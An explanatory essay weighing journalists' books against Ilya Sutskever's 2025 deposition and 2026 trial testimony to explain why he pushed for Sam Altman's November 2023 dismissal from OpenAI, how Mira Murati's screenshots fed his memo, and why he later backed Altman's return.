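On 16 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors met on a secret video call and voted to dismiss Altman. They were Sutskever and the three directors who did not work for the company: Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the website Quora. The next day, according to a statement by Greg Brockman that Fortune (2023) reported, Sutskever asked Altman to join a video meeting at noon, where the board told him he was fired. The four also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned a few hours later. In public, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

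Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion to OpenAI, spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The board instead hired Emmett Shear, a former head of the video service Twitch. By Monday evening, Olson writes, nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too. That day he said he "deeply" regretted his part, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Altman returned, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats on the board.

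Sutskever has since testified twice, first in the October 2025 deposition, partly reproduced in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, and then for about an hour at the trial of Musk's lawsuit on 11 May 2026. His stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), and he told the lawyers that OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. The stake and the fees gave him reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of its chief executive more believable. He also had a reputation to defend, so his more flattering explanations of his own conduct deserve more caution.

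He also told the lawyers that he had not spoken to Hagey for the Wall Street Journal article drawn from her book, so its account of his feelings must come from other people or from documents.

### Why he wanted Altman out

In her chapter "Checkmate", Olson describes a growing conflict between Sutskever and Altman over how quickly OpenAI was turning its research into products. She writes that Toner and McCauley shared Sutskever's fears and had ties to organisations in the effective altruism movement. In her view, the movement was powerful enough to make four directors dismiss the world's most popular chief executive. She also reports that the directors distrusted Altman and felt they had to check almost everything he told them, but she presents Sutskever's own quarrel with him as mainly about safety and rushed commercialisation.

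Hagey emphasizes Altman's honesty, writing that Sutskever "felt that Altman was dishonest and causing chaos", a line Transformer quotes from her book. She also reports a more personal grievance, that Altman had promised both Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, that they could direct the company's research. OpenAI lost months of productive work as a result. The blogger thezvi summarizes Hagey's article in *OpenAI #12*, which openly takes the board's side, and says this was when Sutskever started looking for a way to replace Altman.

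Hao connects Altman's honesty with safety. In the extract on Slashdot, her sources say that Sutskever thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and preventing sound decisions about safety. He told three directors that he did not think Altman was the one "who should have the finger on the button for AGI". According to Hao's reporting, quoted in Fortune (2025), Murati also did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI".

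Sutskever's testimony is closest to Hao's version. He confirmed that his memo to the directors accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. At the trial he said this conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI. For him, honesty and safety were hardly separate motives, because executives who could not rely on what Altman told them could not make good decisions about a dangerous technology. The remark about the button fits this reasoning well, but it rests on journalists' sources and, as far as the public record shows, he has not repeated it under oath.

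Hagey was also right about the charge of dishonesty. The testimony fits less well with Olson's emphasis on commerce. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reported that Sutskever told the court OpenAI had needed "a lot of dollars" to build a large enough computer, and that becoming a for-profit company was the consensus way forward. He could have accepted that and still disliked how fast OpenAI released products. But he also testified that for at least a year he had considered removing Altman. If he remembered correctly, his doubts began before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and so before the rush of products that Olson describes.

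Sutskever and the independent directors were not as united as her chapter suggests. In October 2023 Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever told the lawyers he had thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. He voted with her to dismiss Altman within weeks of the paper's publication.

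Sutskever's own standing probably played some part. The memo had a section on Pachocki, and Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. This was one of the few complaints in the memo that he knew about firsthand, and the one in which he had the most personal stake. Resentment may have made him readier to act, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about what Altman had told him. It is unclear whether the episode started his doubts or only added to them, because neither his testimony nor the summaries of Hagey's account give a firm date for the promise.

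Sutskever's "AGI dictatorship" email of September 2017 already showed some distrust of Altman. In a passage addressed to him, Sutskever wrote on behalf of himself and Brockman, "We don't understand why the CEO title is so important to you," and added that Altman's stated reasons kept changing. The email became public in late 2024, too late for Olson's book but in time for Hao's and Hagey's. It makes a sudden turn against Altman in 2023 less likely, but it does not prove that Sutskever distrusted him continuously for six years. Sutskever worked under Altman for most of that time, and nothing in his testimony indicates that he wanted to remove him that early.

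### Who started it

Transformer's reviewer credits Hagey with showing that Murati and Sutskever led the move against Altman. The usual assumption had long been that the independent directors led it.

Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* gives the sequence of events in Hagey's account. In the summer of 2023, a director learned by chance of a problem with OpenAI's Startup Fund, and the board later found out that Altman owned it. Soon afterwards Sutskever called Toner, which he rarely did. He suggested that she talk to Murati but did not explain why. Murati complained to Toner about Altman's management. She said he had brought someone from human resources to their private meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. Sutskever told Toner about his own concerns only after this. The directors were so unsure of him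 that they wondered whether he was testing their loyalty on Altman's behalf.

Testimony supports much of this. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision. Sutskever said he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", so she did more than answer the board's questions. But he also said the independent directors had asked him for the memo. He thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo, though it could have come from all three.

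These statements are compatible. Sutskever started the conversation, Murati supplied much of the material, and the directors asked for it in writing. The directors also had their own grievances. According to thezvi's summary, Altman had told the board that a safety panel had approved three additions to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one.

The size of the board explains the timing. Hagey wrote that Sutskever had been waiting until the board's make-up allowed him to replace Altman, and Sutskever confirmed this in the deposition. He had needed a majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". When OpenAI had nine directors, a majority was five, and Sutskever and the three independents made only four. Then three directors whom thezvi counts as Altman's allies left without being replaced, which left a board of six, where four votes were enough. The three independents could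 not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever's vote.

Reuters reported that Sutskever had spent about a year gathering evidence, but his deposition better supports the claim that he had spent that time considering Altman's removal. He said he had considered it for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because it had not seemed feasible. He collected the screenshots for the memo after the directors asked for them.

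### The memo and Murati's screenshots

The memo on Altman ran to 52 pages, and Sutskever wrote a second one about Brockman. He told the lawyers that he had thought the right response was "termination". He sent the Altman memo only to the independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he was afraid it would leak. If Altman had learned of the discussions, Sutskever said, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Hagey likewise describes Sutskever as terrified that Altman would find out.

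Olson's chapter mentions neither the memo nor Murati's part in it. Olson writes that the directors could not give executives and investors one clear reason for the dismissal, which accurately describes what they said at the time. According to Hagey's later account, they had dozens of examples but kept quiet largely to protect Murati. When they asked her to replace Altman, they did not even tell her why they had dismissed him, and she later supported his return.

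Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, Sutskever testified. OpenAI's lawyer then went through the memo asking what he had checked, and he had checked very little:

- He wrote that Altman's former employer Y Combinator had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever did not ask Lightcap.
- He wrote that the payments company Stripe had essentially fired Brockman. That also came from Murati, and he did not ask Brockman.
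- He accused Altman of misrepresenting the opinion of Jason Kwon, a company lawyer, on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review. He had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether the review had taken place.
- He wrote that Altman had set Murati against Daniela Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. His source was Murati.

When the lawyer asked Sutskever why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it "didn't occur" to him. "I fully believed the information that Mira was giving me," he said. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" and now thought that second-hand reports should lead to further investigation. The memo suggested several people for the directors to talk to, but he didn't know whether they had.

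The most important thing the deposition adds to the books is that Murati's complaints, Sutskever's complaints and the large file of evidence were, to a considerable extent, one source. In Hagey's account they seem like three. The directors had also heard from Murati directly, so the memo repeated some of what she had already told them.

Sutskever's reliance on Murati did not make the charges false. A genuine screenshot shows what someone wrote, whoever supplied it. According to Hagey's reporting, Murati asked the lawyer about Altman's claim regarding GPT-4 Turbo, and the lawyer denied having said it. The screenshots may have left out context, however, and Sutskever was in no position to know whether they did. When asked, he said he had not since learned any facts that changed his view of that episode. Murati has said that everything she shared with the board was accurate.

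According to Hagey, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, though McCauley had said no such thing. The deposition also does not settle whether Altman told this lie, which thezvi considers the worst in Hagey's account. Sutskever confirmed that he and Altman had discussed Toner's departure but could not recall the specifics.

### Why he supported Altman's return

Olson describes Sutskever spending a weekend in intense discussion with OpenAI's executives and meeting Brockman's wife, Anna, who wept and begged him to change his mind. Sutskever had conducted the couple's wedding at OpenAI's office four years earlier. Olson thinks many employees had a financial reason to want Altman back, because they were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion. In Hao's account, Sutskever's resolve "immediately started to crack" once OpenAI seemed likely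 to fall apart, and he pleaded with the other directors to reconsider.

He gave much the same reason in court. "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he said, in testimony quoted by Calcalist. According to Observer, he called his support for Altman's return a "Hail Mary", a last attempt with little chance of success. In the deposition he denied worrying that weekend about losing his shares. No one can check that, and he had a great deal of money at stake, but in Hao's account he also acted out of fear for the company.

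Hagey wrote that Sutskever expected employees to cheer the dismissal and was astounded when they did not. He corrected her, saying he had not expected cheering, only that they would not "feel strongly either way". His account makes him seem less vain, but he still misjudged how employees would react.

Olson reports that when executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this would be consistent with the company's mission. Sutskever confirmed the exchange. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

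Sutskever also said that on the Saturday or Sunday after the dismissal, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know which company had approached the other first. He joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

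Within days, the press had reported an approach to Anthropic. Olson's chapter does not mention it, nor do the main extracts and summaries of Hao's and Hagey's accounts. The approach helps explain what Sutskever meant by saving the company. By Monday most of OpenAI's staff were threatening to leave for Microsoft, and he had already heard his fellow directors discuss handing the company's leadership to a competitor. He wanted OpenAI to survive as a separate organisation, and Altman's return had become the most likely way to achieve that.

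Sutskever does not seem to have changed his mind about Altman. He publicly apologised for taking part in the board's actions but did not withdraw the charges. At the trial he defended his reasons for the dismissal but criticised how the board had carried it out. He said the directors were inexperienced, had rushed, and had accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good". He was one of the directors and had considered dismissing Altman for more than a year.

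### Altman's reply

Altman testified the day after Sutskever and rejected the descriptions of him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he told the court. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, who joined the board after the dismissal, said that Altman had been forthright with him and the other directors. Brownell reported in *‘Shockingly painful’* that Altman called Sutskever's part in the dismissal "shockingly painful" but also described him as "a credit to humanity".

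The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the firm found that the old board acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary, and the company had an obvious interest in the result. Still, the finding about trust agrees with the memo and with Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

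Hagey quotes a Y Combinator partner who reads that pattern more sympathetically. In the partner's view, Altman tries to do the right thing, but he avoids conflict and sometimes moves so fast that he breaks trust. Altman has also said that he was too reluctant to face conflict. That reluctance could explain the promises to Sutskever and Pachocki, since a manager who dislikes disappointing people may tell each of them what they want to hear. It doesn't explain as well why Altman would tell Murati that a lawyer had waived a safety review, if he did.
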